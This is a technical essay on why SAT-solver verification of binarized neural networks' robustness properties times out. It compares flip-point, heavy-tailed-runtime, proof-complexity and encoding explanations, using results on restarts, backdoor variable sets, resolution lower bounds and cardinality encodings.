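In a robustness query, the threshold is the perturbation limit ε. The flip point is the critical ε, the largest limit at which the network provably keeps the correct label for a given image. Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated it for 12 digit-classifying ReLU networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They used a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits a query into cases and discards each case that its computed bounds settle. They searched among 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399 and allowed an hour per query.

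Each search ends with the largest ε that the verifier proved safe and the smallest at which it found an adversarial image. If the verifier answers every query, these are neighbours on the grid. For 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs, it ran out of time or memory, or hit some other error, on queries in between. Bosman and colleagues used a different verifier on two larger traffic-sign networks with ordinary training, and this happened for 25% and 63% of the test images. They attribute the many failures on their harder networks to the complexity of queries around the "transition phase".

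These counts can't establish this view, though it may well be right. They include only failures between the two final values, and a binary search makes most of its later queries near the flip anyway. On the digit networks' training images alone, 322 queries ended in a timeout or a memory error, so some failures probably occurred elsewhere. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also reports many one-hour timeouts, particularly where the answer changes. But its search moved towards the flip from both sides in steps of 0.002 and stopped at a timeout, so the procedure itself concentrated both queries and timeouts in that region.

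Distance from the flip is also hard to separate from the number of inputs that a query covers. Jia and Rinard found that their BNN queries became slower as ε grew, which they attributed to the larger set of allowed inputs. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, a 2022 paper on a different kind of verifier, reports that time grew roughly exponentially with the size of the set once the verifier had to refine its bounds. Under either explanation, times should rise on the way to the flip. Beyond it, they should fall again if distance is what matters, but keep rising if size is. The timeouts of Narodytska and colleagues became rarer with larger ε on two datasets, which size alone doesn't explain, but became far more common on the third.

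Solving times at different confidence thresholds are ambiguous in the same way. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks whether small input changes can alter any decision the network makes with at least a given confidence. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, one version of the query timed out at a confidence of 0.6, took 6,742 seconds at 0.7 and took 182 seconds at 0.99. The paper's explanation is that a higher threshold leaves fewer inputs to check. The times also fit the flip-point explanation if the answer flips at or below 0.6.

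A direct test would take one BNN and one property, find the point where the answer flips, and plot a SAT solver's solving time against the distance from that point on both sides. A brief literature search found no such measurement, though one may exist.

### What one could do about it

If the explanation is correct, the simplest remedy is to change the property slightly. An engineer who needs to know that no image looks strongly like both a stop sign and a priority-road sign might accept a proof for a threshold of 80% instead of 60%, which may be much easier to get. This doesn't help when the requirement fixes the threshold.

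Another option is to search from both sides for the value of ε where the answer flips, and report the range in which it must lie. Bosman and colleagues ran two queries at once with different values of ε, since an answer to one can make the other unnecessary. For the digit networks, running queries in parallel cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, although total processor time rose by a quarter.

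A solver can also reuse work across related queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conflicts that the verifier learned at larger values of ε when it checks smaller ones. This is sound because the smaller set of inputs lies inside the larger one, so a combination that is impossible in the larger set is also impossible in the smaller one. For the two-class queries, the same logic would let a solver reuse clauses about the network's signals from the 40% query in the 60% query, because any image that reaches 60% also reaches 40%. It couldn't reuse all the clauses from the 95% query at 60%, since some of them may exclude images that score between the two. But the 40% query is easy, and a solver that meets few conflicts there learns few clauses to reuse.

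## The view that the solver made unlucky choices

Unlike the flip-point explanation, this view attributes a timeout to the solver's choices rather than to the query. In a single run, the solver makes a very large number of decisions, many of them close to arbitrary. The 60% query on Traffic 2 may not be especially hard. The solver may have made a few bad decisions early on and then spent 90 minutes searching where there was nothing to find. With a different seed, the same program might have finished in minutes.

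Gomes and colleagues (2000) showed that runs like this exist by solving the same problem thousands of times. Their solvers normally branched on the variable with the best heuristic score. For these runs, the solvers instead picked at random among all variables whose scores were within a set percentage of the best. The search still covered every possibility, so every run would eventually have reached the right answer.

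One of their problems was to complete a Latin square, an 11-by-11 grid in which each of 11 symbols must appear exactly once in every row and column. 30% of the cells were already filled in. Half of the runs finished after at most one backtrack (a return to an earlier decision), but 0.5% had no solution after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs needed 1,000 backtracks or fewer, but 5% had found no solution after a million.

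Gomes and colleagues estimated the tail exponent α for eight such cases, counting backtracks instead of seconds:

| Problem | Runs | α |
|---|---|---|
| Latin square, order 11, 30% filled | 9,731 | 0.466 |
| Latin square, order 15, 30% filled | 10,000 | 0.319 |
| Latin square, order 15, 40% filled | 10,000 | 0.153 |
| Latin square, order 30, 55% filled | 10,000 | 0.392 |
| School timetabling | 10,000 | 0.219 |
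| Logistics planning, solver Satz | 1,442 | 0.360 |
| Logistics planning, solver Relsat | 1,000 | 0.670 |
| Register allocation | 10,000 | 0.102 |

Every exponent is below 1, so the mean is infinite. For register allocation, α is so small that running the solver a thousand times longer would only halve the share of unfinished runs, since 1000^0.102 ≈ 2. For Relsat on the logistics problem, the same increase would cut that share by a factor of about 100.

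Heavy tails were common in these experiments, but some easy problems and a planning problem about stacking blocks didn't have them.

### How a few bad decisions make a long run

*Formal Models of Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Combinatorial Search* (Chen, Gomes and Selman, 2001) gave a mathematical account of these tails, and *Substructure in SAT* (Williams, 2013) presents a simple version. Suppose a formula becomes easy once one special variable x has a value. At each decision, the solver picks x with probability 1 − p and some other variable with probability p. Each variable it picks before x doubles the work, because the solver has to explore both values of that variable.

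More generally, let each such miss multiply the work by b. A run with i misses then costs bⁱ steps and has probability (1 − p)pⁱ. A run costs at least bⁱ steps exactly when the first i decisions all miss x, so

Pr(T ≥ bⁱ) = pⁱ

Writing L for bⁱ turns this into

Pr(T ≥ L) = L^(−α), with α = log_b(1/p)

This is a power law, even though the number of misses itself has a perfectly ordinary distribution. Long rows of misses become exponentially rare, but their cost grows exponentially too. (Williams's slides give the exponent as k + 1 where the assumptions imply k, which doesn't affect α.)

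With b = 2 and p = 0.6, α is about 0.74. The solver finishes in one step 40% of the time and in at most two steps 64% of the time. To find the mean, multiply each cost by its probability and add up the results:

0.4 + 0.48 + 0.576 + 0.6912 + …

Each term is 1.2 times the one before, so the sum, which is the mean number of steps without restarts, is infinite. A solver that gives up after one step and starts again succeeds on 40% of its attempts, so it needs 2.5 steps on average.

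The result is very sensitive to how well the solver chooses. If p were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the mean without restarts would be three steps. With b = 2, the mean becomes infinite once p reaches one half.

Clause learning should make the tail lighter, because the solver can jump back over the variables it picked before x when they play no part in a conflict. This lowers b in the model. With b = 1.5 and p still 0.6, α rises to 1.26 and the mean falls to four steps. In the logistics experiment, the tail was lighter for Relsat than for Satz. Relsat had a limited form of clause learning and could jump back over irrelevant decisions, while Satz relied on its choice of variables. The solvers also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

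### Backdoors

Real formulas rarely depend on a single variable, but a small group of variables may play the same role. Williams, Gomes and Selman called such a group a "backdoor" in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (2003). The definition depends on a "sub-solver", a fast procedure such as propagation that either answers correctly or gives up. A set of variables is a backdoor if at least one way of setting them lets the sub-solver find a satisfying assignment for the rest. It is a strong backdoor if every way of setting them lets the sub-solver determine whether the rest is satisfiable.

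Williams, Gomes and Selman looked for small backdoors by running a randomised version of Satz and recording how few variables it had to set before its simplification steps could solve the rest of the formula. They tested five satisfiable formulas from planning, circuit design and similar areas, with 1,235 to 8,704 variables. The smallest sets they found had between 12 and 53 variables, and the logistics formula needed only 12 of its 6,783.

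This would explain why some runs are so short. Twelve variables have only 4,096 possible settings, so a solver that branches on them first finishes quickly. A solver that starts with other variables may search an enormous number of combinations, none of which can lead to a solution.

There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, so the solver needs its heuristic to help it find the backdoor. Suppose that each decision has an even chance of choosing a new backdoor variable. The first 12 decisions then cover the whole backdoor about once in 4,096 attempts, and a successful attempt has at most 4,096 settings to check. If the solver restarts after every 4,096 settings, it needs about 17 million checks on average, which is feasible. Williams and colleagues proved more generally that a suitable restart strategy solves the formula in polynomial time if the backdoor grows no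 faster than the logarithm of the number of variables and the heuristic picks backdoor variables with some constant probability.

The input bits of a BNN query always form a strong backdoor, because propagation computes everything else once they have values. Traffic 2 has 2,352 of them, far too many for the backdoor to be useful. Much smaller backdoors may exist, but that has to be tested, and Williams and colleagues tested no neural network formulas. Some formulas have no small backdoor. *Satisfiability Solvers*, a 2008 survey, reports backdoors of roughly 30% of the variables for random 3-SAT near the flip point. In a formula with 1,000 variables, that is about 300, and a solver would almost never make lucky choices for all of them.

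### When to restart

The obvious remedy for an unlucky run is to stop it and try again. Suppose that the solver stops each attempt after c backtracks, that the attempts are independent, and that each one fails with probability q. The total number of backtracks S then satisfies

Pr(S > s) ≤ q^⌊s/c⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The right-hand side shrinks exponentially, so restarts eliminate the heavy tail whatever the distribution of a single run looks like, provided that an attempt has some chance of success before the cutoff.

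The difficulty is choosing c. Gomes and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs on the logistics problem with Satz:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Attempts that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, more than 99% of attempts fail. Raising the cutoff from 16 to 250 makes each attempt take up to 16 times as much computation but only doubles its chance of success.

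Restarts reduced the solving time for the logistics problem from 108 minutes to an average of 95 seconds. A circuit-design problem that Satz hadn't solved in 24 hours took an average of 165 seconds with restarts. The stacking problem without a heavy tail improved only from 30 minutes to 23. But these averages don't include the time spent finding a good cutoff. Gomes and colleagues made up to 10,000 trial runs per problem to find one, which isn't an option for someone who wants a single answer about a network.

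Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman had already proposed a schedule in 1993 that requires no such knowledge. The lengths of the attempts are powers of two, and whenever the solver has completed two attempts of one length, it makes one attempt of twice that length:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The first 15 attempts take 32 units of time. The cutoff is 1 in eight of them, 2 in four, 4 in two and 8 in one, so each cutoff gets eight units. The solver in effect divides its time equally among the cutoffs. After t units it has used about log₂ t different cutoffs, so the best of them has had about 1/log₂ t of the time. This is why, as *Satisfiability Solvers* reports, the expected running time is within a logarithmic factor of that of the best fixed cutoff. According to the survey, the schedule is often too slow in practice, and some solvers increase the cutoff geometrically or linearly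 instead.

Restarts can help even if the tail isn't a power law. In *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) proved that restarts are useful for every long-tailed runtime distribution. "Long-tailed" here means that the longer a run has lasted, the less likely it is to finish in the next hour, with the chance falling towards zero. They studied local-search solvers, but the argument depends on the distribution, not the type of solver.

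### Running many copies at once

Another remedy is a portfolio, which runs several solvers, or several copies of one solver with different seeds, and stops when any of them finishes. If one run has the tail L^(−α), then m independent runs all take at least L steps with probability

(L^(−α))ᵐ = L^(−mα)

With m copies, the exponent is m times as large. In the example with α = 0.74, two copies are enough to make the mean finite. Sixteen copies would raise the exponent for register allocation from 0.102 to 1.6.

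Portfolios also benefit from unusually short runs. On the logistics problem, roughly 2% of runs found a solution within 200 backtracks, while 70% needed more than 100,000. If 100 copies ran for 200 backtracks each, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time. A single run of 100,000 backtracks, five times the portfolio's total, has only a 30% chance of success. Gomes and colleagues point out that this explains why ten processors can sometimes solve a problem more than ten times as fast as one.

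But Cheng and colleagues already used 16 threads for the 60% query on Traffic 2, and it still timed out. To see how much this matters, treat the threads as independent runs that each have some chance of finishing within 90 minutes:

| Chance for one thread | Chance that all 16 fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 65,536 |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 85% |

It's therefore very unlikely that a typical run would have finished in time and this one was just unlucky. But it's still possible that one run in a hundred would finish in time. In that case, 16 threads would usually all fail, but there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 runs with different seeds would finish. The calculation overstates the evidence if the threads shared learned clauses or slowed each other down by competing for memory, because they would then count as fewer than 16 independent full-speed runs.

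### Do current solvers still have unlucky runs?

When Gomes and colleagues ran their experiments, frequent restarts were not yet standard. Relsat's developers had added restarts independently, but only with a fixed, high cutoff. Restarts have been a routine part of CDCL since the solver zChaff, according to *Satisfiability Solvers*. The solver that got stuck on Traffic 2 therefore probably had restarts, the standard remedy for heavy tails, built in, and the exponents in the table above don't apply to it.

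However, a CDCL solver keeps its learned clauses when it restarts, so successive attempts aren't independent, and the proof that restarts eliminate the tail no longer applies. If the learned clauses send the search in the wrong direction, restarting won't remove them.

Krüger and colleagues found evidence of such an effect. They took 53 formulas from the 2020 SAT Competition, each of which had taken an earlier version of Glucose between 30 and 83 minutes. They ran Glucose 4.1 on each formula and saved every clause it learned. Then they made 5,000 variants of each formula by adding a random 1% of its saved clauses, and ran Glucose on every variant. The added clauses didn't change the satisfying assignments and typically made the formula only 3% larger. The researchers introduced time limits after some early runs proved very long, and for 12 of the 53 formulas at least one variant reached its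 limit without an answer.

With these hints, the mean running time fell for 31 formulas but rose for 21. Glucose had solved every original formula within 95 minutes, but some of the variants took more than ten days, over 150 times as long. A longer list of clauses slows propagation, but that can't fully explain the increases, because the mean number of conflicts also rose for six formulas.

Krüger and colleagues could describe the running times with Weibull distributions or mixtures of several. A basic Weibull distribution has

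Pr(T > t) = e^(−(t/a)^k)

where a sets the scale. If k is below 1, the distribution is long-tailed, but its mean and variance are finite. For one graph-colouring formula, the time beyond the fastest run fitted a Weibull distribution with k = 0.88. About one run in 2,000 would then last longer than 10a, compared with one in 22,000 for an exponential distribution. With the power law 1/t, one run in ten lasts longer than ten times the minimum. Bad luck with Glucose on this formula is real, but much milder than what Gomes and colleagues saw.

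For about a third of the formulas, the distribution of at least one measure of the solver's work had several separate peaks. This suggests that the added clauses put the solver into one of a few regimes, some much slower than others. Krüger and colleagues conclude that a solver should occasionally discard its learned clauses as well as its decisions. Their experiment changed the added clauses but not the seed, so it doesn't directly measure how much running time varies with the seed alone.

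Another way to vary a run is to shuffle the formula. Reordering the clauses or renaming the variables does not change the answer, but it can change how a solver breaks ties, and so the whole search. *Satisfiability Solvers* describes "exceptionally hard" random formulas that have so few constraints that they ought to be easy. Researchers found that they could solve these formulas easily after renaming the variables or switching to another heuristic, so the difficulty came from the combination of formula and solver. *On the Configuration of More and Less Expressive Logic Programs* (2022) applies the same idea to current solvers, including CaDiCaL and Glucose. It tunes the order of clauses and variables, because listing important clauses early may lead the solver to the difficult part of the problem sooner. It also cautions that random shuffling can replace one bias with another.

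For a stuck BNN query, shuffling and reseeding are easy to try because neither changes the network or the property. On Jia and Rinard's slow image, for example, stopping after ten seconds and trying a few new seeds would have lost less than a minute if the image is hard, and would probably have saved about 20 minutes if the first run was unlucky.

### Luck can't shorten the shortest proof

All eight exponents in the table come from problems that have a solution. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on problems without one. They show two unsolvable Latin squares, one best fit by a gamma distribution and the other by a normal distribution, both of which have thin tails.

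A run on an unsatisfiable formula has to finish a proof, and no seed can make that proof shorter than the shortest one the solver can produce. If the shortest proof has ten billion steps and the solver performs 100,000 steps per second, every run takes at least 27 hours. Sixteen or even a thousand threads with different seeds would all time out at 90 minutes.

Above that minimum, the solver's choices still matter. Of the 53 formulas that Krüger and colleagues tested, 34 were unsatisfiable, and the added clauses increased the mean running time for nine of them. Restarts can rescue unlucky runs, and they may also lead to shorter proofs by letting the solver combine useful clauses from different parts of the search. *Learning-Sensitive Backdoors with Restarts* extends the idea of a backdoor to solvers that learn clauses as they search. It proves that restarts can make the smallest backdoor exponentially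 smaller for solvers that can't jump back over irrelevant decisions.

The two slow queries of Cheng and colleagues therefore differ in how much luck could explain. On MNIST 1, an input with both scores at 60% exists, so a lucky run could have found one right away, and the 90-minute timeout with the plain encoding may have been partly bad luck. On Traffic 2, nobody knows whether such an input exists. If it doesn't, the solver could have answered within 90 minutes, whatever the seed, only if a short enough proof exists.

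## The view that every proof is long

Some unsatisfiable formulas have no short resolution proof, so an ordinary CDCL solver times out on them whatever the seed, restart schedule or order of decisions. If the 60% query on Traffic 2 is unsatisfiable and its formula is one of these, 300 more runs would have failed as the first did.

Researchers in proof complexity, which studies how long the shortest proofs are, have proved that every resolution proof is long for several families of formulas. These theorems apply to any solver that reasons by resolution, including ones that nobody has written yet.

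### From a run to a proof

A resolution proof of unsatisfiability is a list of clauses. Each one is either a clause of the formula or the result of merging two earlier clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation. The last is the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true. The length of the proof is the number of clauses in the list. The earlier example with four clauses over a and b has a proof of length seven: the four clauses, then a, ¬a, and the empty clause.

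Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2011), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning*, showed how a solver's run relates to a resolution proof. To learn a clause, the solver merges clauses it already has. Each merge removes a different variable, so with n variables, learning a clause takes at most n merges. A run that learns c clauses, counting the empty clause at the end, therefore gives a resolution proof with at most c × n merges. Restarts and backjumps don't add merges, because they don't create clauses.

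The same inequality gives a lower bound on the solver's work. If every proof needs at least L merges, the solver has to learn at least L/n clauses, where n is the number of variables. For a formula with 10,000 variables and a shortest proof of 10¹⁵ merges, the solver has to learn at least 10¹¹ clauses, even with perfect decisions.

Backtracking solvers without clause learning produce "tree-like" proofs, which have to derive a clause again every time they use it. For some formulas, the shortest tree-like proof is exponentially longer than the shortest proof that can reuse clauses.

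### The pigeonhole formula

The best-known hard example claims that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two pigeons in the same hole. A variable pᵢⱼ records whether pigeon i sits in hole j. For each pigeon there is a clause that gives it a hole,

pᵢ₁ ∨ pᵢ₂ ∨ … ∨ pᵢₙ

and for each hole and each pair of pigeons there is a clause that keeps them apart:

¬pᵢⱼ ∨ ¬pₖⱼ

With 100 holes, the pigeonhole formula has 10,100 variables and 505,101 clauses, fewer clauses than many BNN formulas. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of its shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) notes that proofs of roughly that length exist, so the bound is close to the actual length of the shortest proof.

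In *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, a survey for people who build solvers, Nordström (2015) says the reason is that resolution "really cannot count". A clause can exclude only one combination of values for its variables, so a resolution proof cannot state in a single line that, for example, "at least 50 of these 100 variables are true". This matters for BNNs because every neuron computes a count.

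CryptoMiniSat, the solver that got stuck on Traffic 2, also handles "exclusive or" constraints by Gaussian elimination, as Yang and colleagues describe, which lets it go beyond resolution in one respect. This may not help with counting either. Braun (2026) claims in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* that a version of the formula with hole numbers in binary has only long proofs, even if each line may combine exclusive-or equations. Braun wrote the manuscript with substantial help from AI models, and it doesn't seem to have been peer reviewed yet. The stated bound starts at 2³² holes, where it gives a minimum of about 4 × 10⁵⁵ lines. Bounds of this kind describe how proof length grows and may not apply to formulas of a size that anyone would solve.

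### A proof system that can count

Cutting planes is a proof system whose lines are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. A proof may add two inequalities, multiply one by a positive whole number, or divide one by a common factor of its coefficients. After dividing, it may round the constant, because the other side is a whole number. The proof ends with an impossible inequality such as 0 ≥ 1.

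The pigeonhole formula has a short proof in this system, which Nordström credits to Cook and colleagues (1987). For one hole and three pigeons, write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for "pigeon 1, 2 or 3 is in this hole". The clauses become

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1,  x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1,  x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

Adding them gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives 1.5 on the right, which rounds down, so

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

Further pigeons join one at a time. Suppose the proof already has "at most one" for the first k pigeons. Take k − 1 copies of that inequality and add the k inequalities that pair the new pigeon with each of the others. The result is

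k(x₁ + … + xₖ₊₁) ≤ 2k − 1

and dividing by k and rounding down leaves 1 on the right again. Once every hole has its "at most one", adding up the holes shows that at most n pigeons have a place. Adding up the pigeon clauses shows that at least n + 1 do. The whole proof uses each clause once, so for 100 holes it takes roughly half a million additions.

The subset cardinality formula, which Nordström also describes, is closer to a BNN. In one example, an 11-by-11 grid has 45 marked cells, with four in every row and column except for one row and one column that have five. Each marked cell is a variable. At least half of the variables in each row must be true and at least half in each column must be false, rounding up for the groups of five. The rows therefore require at least 23 true variables and the columns at least 23 false ones, for a total of 46, but there are only 45 variables. The cutting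 planes proof consists of this addition. Mikša and Nordström proved in 2014 that every resolution proof is exponentially long for larger grids whose marked cells are well spread out.

Solvers that use cutting planes don't automatically benefit from them. Sat4j, for example, solves pigeonhole problems very quickly when they are written as inequalities but takes exponential time when they are written as clauses. Nordström explains that the reasoning of such solvers is no stronger than resolution if their input is in CNF.

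### Random formulas and wide clauses

Formulas without a hidden counting argument can also have long proofs. Chvátal and Szemerédi (1988) proved, according to Nordström, that random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses to be unsatisfiable, at a clause-to-variable ratio of about 4.5 or more, almost always need resolution proofs of exponential length. The rate at which proof length grows can fall as the ratio rises, so the result is compatible with solving times that peak near the flip point. For unsatisfiable random formulas near the flip point, the two explanations may describe the same difficulty.

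Most lower bounds of this kind now come from a theorem that Ben-Sasson and Wigderson published in 2001. The width of a proof is the number of literals in its largest clause. If w is the smallest width that any proof of a formula can have, and N is the size of the formula, then

length ≥ exp(c × w² / N)

for some positive constant c, provided that the clauses of the formula itself are short. The idea is to turn a short proof into a narrow one. Setting a literal to true removes every clause that contains it. Some literal occurs in a good share of the wide clauses, so if there are few of them, a small number of well-chosen settings removes them all. A formula for which every proof contains a very wide clause therefore can't have a short proof.

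For large formulas, the theorem gives a useful bound only when the required width is large. The ordinary MNIST queries of Narodytska and colleagues averaged about 5 million clauses. Ignoring the constant, the bound for a formula of that size is trivial until w exceeds √5,000,000, or about 2,200 literals. Smaller widths don't imply long proofs. For example, the "ordering" formulas, which claim that some finite ordered set has no smallest element, need a width of about the cube root of N but have proofs whose length is only proportional to N.

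In the other direction, narrow proofs are fairly short, because there are fewer than (3n)ʷ different clauses of width at most w on n variables. With 1,000 variables and a width of 3, there are fewer than 27 billion.

### Counting on the last layer

The two-class queries on Traffic 2 also contain a counting argument. Cheng and colleagues didn't make the following calculation, which leaves out the constant bias input.

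By the same count as in the rough calculation for the flip point, the two scores add up to at most 2n − d if the classes' weights differ at d of the n signals in the last hidden layer. Both scores can't reach t if 2t is larger than that, so the query is unsatisfiable when

d > 2(n − t)

For the harder thresholds in the 2017 experiments this gives:

| Network | Signals n | Threshold t | Last layer excludes it if |
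|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 100 | 60 | d > 80 |
| MNIST 1 | 100 | 90 | d > 20 |
| Traffic 2 | 500 | 300 | d > 400 |
| Traffic 2 | 500 | 475 | d > 50 |

The bias can raise each score by at most one, which adds at most two to each limit on d.

So the last layer can rule out the 95% threshold on Traffic 2 if two classes differ at just a tenth of the 500 signals, but to rule out the 60% threshold they would have to differ at more than four fifths. Cheng and colleagues don't print the weights, so d is unknown, but a value above 400 would be unusual. Random weights would differ at about 250 signals. Training could make two particular classes differ at more, but it can't do this for every pair. With ten classes, at most 25 of the 45 pairs can differ at any one signal, so the average of d over all pairs is at most 278. This limit is lower with more classes.

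In cutting planes, the argument uses only the two score constraints and the fact that no variable exceeds 1, so the proof takes at most about a thousand additions. It does not involve the 2,352 input bits or the first two hidden layers.

At 60%, a proof would probably have to involve those layers. If d is 250, about 4 × 10¹³⁹ of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible signal patterns give both classes a score of 300 or more. To prove the property, the solver would have to show that no image produces any of these patterns. That could make every proof long, but a few facts about which signals can occur together might exclude all of the patterns at once.

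An engineer who has the weights can compute d before starting a solver. If d is large enough, this proves the property. Otherwise, the engineer can still soundly add the inequality "the two scores sum to at most 2n − d" to the query, so the solver doesn't have to derive it.

### New variables can shorten a proof

Resolution can also carry out the last-layer argument if the formula has the right variables. Suppose the encoding keeps a running count for each class, with variables such as "at least c of the first i signals agree with class 1", and both counts go through the signals in the same order. Let M be the largest total the two counts can reach after i signals. For each c, resolution can derive the two-literal clause "the first count is below c or the second is below M − c + 1". Each clause follows in a few steps from those for the previous signal. With 500 signals and at most 501 values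 of c, about 250,000 such clauses are enough to reach a contradiction.

Without variables for the running counts, even stating the condition "at least 475 of 500" takes about 2 × 10⁴³ clauses. Circuits that group the signals differently for the two classes may have no comparably short proof, so it is unclear whether the formulas of Cheng and colleagues had one. Their solver took over half an hour on the 95% query. If d is near 250, that is very slow for a result that follows from a few hundred additions.

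The pigeonhole formula shows how strong this effect can be. Extended resolution is resolution with permission to introduce new variables as abbreviations, and Haken noted that it has proofs of polynomial length for the same formulas. The usual trick removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. For each of the first n pigeons and the first n − 1 holes, a new variable qᵢⱼ stands for

pᵢⱼ ∨ (pᵢₙ ∧ pₙ₊₁,ⱼ)

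The new variables describe the arrangement after the last pigeon leaves and whichever pigeon was in the last hole moves into the vacated hole. They satisfy the pigeonhole clauses for n pigeons and n − 1 holes. Repeating the step leads to two pigeons and one hole, an immediate contradiction. All the steps together need only about n³/3 new variables.

An ordinary CDCL solver doesn't introduce abbreviations like this, so it depends on the variables that the encoding provides. Beame and colleagues use extra variables in another way, to steer a solver through a known proof. They add one variable for each clause of the proof, and setting that variable to false makes every literal in the clause false. The resulting conflict lets the solver learn exactly that clause. This is a theoretical device, because it requires the proof in advance, but it shows that new variables can make a proof easier to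 find as well as shorter.

### What is known about neural network formulas

Some BNN queries have only long resolution proofs. The construction in the NP-completeness proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a BNN with one neuron per clause. If the neurons are written directly as clauses, setting the helper input and the outputs to the values the property requires leaves exactly the original formula. Fixing variables never makes the shortest resolution proof longer, so the shortest proof for the query is at least as long as the shortest proof for the formula. Random unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs, so the BNN queries built from them do too.

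However, these networks take their weights from a formula, and there seems to be no published lower bound on proof length for a trained network. The nearest results concern other questions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) deals with proofs about ReLU networks. Each proof is a tree that copies the verifier's search tree, so its size shows how much work that verifier did, which may be far more than necessary. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the time to verify a shallow ReLU network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, is fixed.

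Robustness queries on BNNs provide some evidence against this view. Yang and colleagues' solver handles neurons natively but still learns ordinary clauses, and it answered every query in their benchmark. So none of the 125 unsatisfiable queries can have needed an astronomical number of learned clauses, though none of them was a two-class query.

### Short proofs that solvers miss

A timeout is weak evidence that every proof is long, because the solver may have failed to find a short one. Nordström reports a 2011 theoretical result by Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche that a CDCL solver with ideal decisions needs at most polynomially more steps than the shortest resolution proof. *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) gives a result that does not assume ideal decisions but covers only formulas with narrow proofs. Both results assume that the solver never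 deletes a learned clause, but real solvers delete up to 95% of them.

In practice, formulas with short proofs can be harder for solvers than formulas that need longer ones. Subset cardinality formulas from very regular grids have short proofs, even tree-like ones, but Nordström reports that they are harder for CDCL solvers than formulas from random grids. Replacing the usual decision heuristic with a fixed order based on the grid makes the solver very fast. Beame and colleagues saw exponential speed-ups on pebbling formulas, which also have short proofs, when they took the decision order from the original problem description.

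Researchers usually cannot measure the length of the shortest proof for a given formula. Even computing the smallest possible width of a resolution proof, meaning the size of its largest clause, takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding one short proof would refute the view that every proof is long for that query, but confirming the view would take a mathematical argument about that particular network.

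A satisfiable query has no proof of unsatisfiability, but long proofs can still delay the solver in finding a satisfying input. A wrong early decision may leave the solver with a subproblem that has no solutions, which it must refute before undoing the decision unless it restarts first. Beame and colleagues cite a 2001 paper in which Achlioptas and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove lower bounds on the running time of particular algorithms on satisfiable formulas. The plain-encoding timeout on MNIST 1 at 60%, where a solution existed, may have happened this way. The timeout on Traffic 2 may have too, if its unanswered query is satisfiable.

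## The view that the encoding is at fault

On this view, many timeouts come from the translation into clauses. The same query can produce very different formulas, and the 60% query on MNIST 1 timed out in one encoding but not in the other. A bad translation can make the formula so large that every step of the search is slow, or it can hide consequences that are obvious from the neuron's count.

### Counting with clauses

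By adding variables for a running count, a sequential counter avoids the 2 × 10²⁹ clauses that a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would otherwise need. Take the five-input neuron from earlier, whose output y is true if at least three of a₁ to a₅ are true. Let s(i, c) stand for "at least c of the first i inputs agree". This holds if c of the first i − 1 inputs already agree, or if c − 1 of them do and input i agrees too:

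s(i, c) ↔ s(i−1, c) ∨ (aᵢ ∧ s(i−1, c−1))

Each definition takes at most four short clauses, and y is s(5, 3). This neuron needs seven extra variables and 28 clauses, compared with 20 clauses in the direct encoding. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, the counter needs only about 2,500 extra variables and 10,000 clauses.

The counter preserves all of the neuron's logic. Suppose y is false and a₁ and a₃ are true. Propagation sets s(2, 1) and then s(3, 2) to true, because two of the first three inputs are true. Since y is false, s(4, 3) must also be false. A true a₄ would make s(4, 3) true, so a₄ must be false. Similar steps make a₂ and a₅ false. The 20 direct clauses lead to the same conclusions.

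The solver can also branch on the counter's variables. If y is true and the solver decides that s(3, 2) is false, at most one of the first three inputs agrees, and propagation makes both a₄ and a₅ true. This one decision covers four combinations of the first three inputs. Learned clauses can include such counts too, which made a short proof possible for some two-class queries. But a network has a counter for every neuron, so most of the formula's variables are partial counts, and a decision on one may have little to do with the property.

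The number of variables and clauses in a sequential counter grows at most in proportion to n × b, where n is the number of inputs and b is the threshold. For one hidden layer of Traffic 2, with 500 neurons that each have 500 inputs and a threshold of about 250, this comes to roughly 125 million clauses.

A cardinality network needs only O(n log² b) clauses to check whether at least b of n inputs are true. It sorts the inputs so that the true ones come first, and the b-th output gives the answer. The smallest such network takes two inputs and has the outputs "at least one is true" and "both are true". Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, use it to encode the condition that both inputs are true. Their clauses leave the "at least one is true" output free to take either value, so the solver has an extra variable to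 assign that makes no difference to the query.

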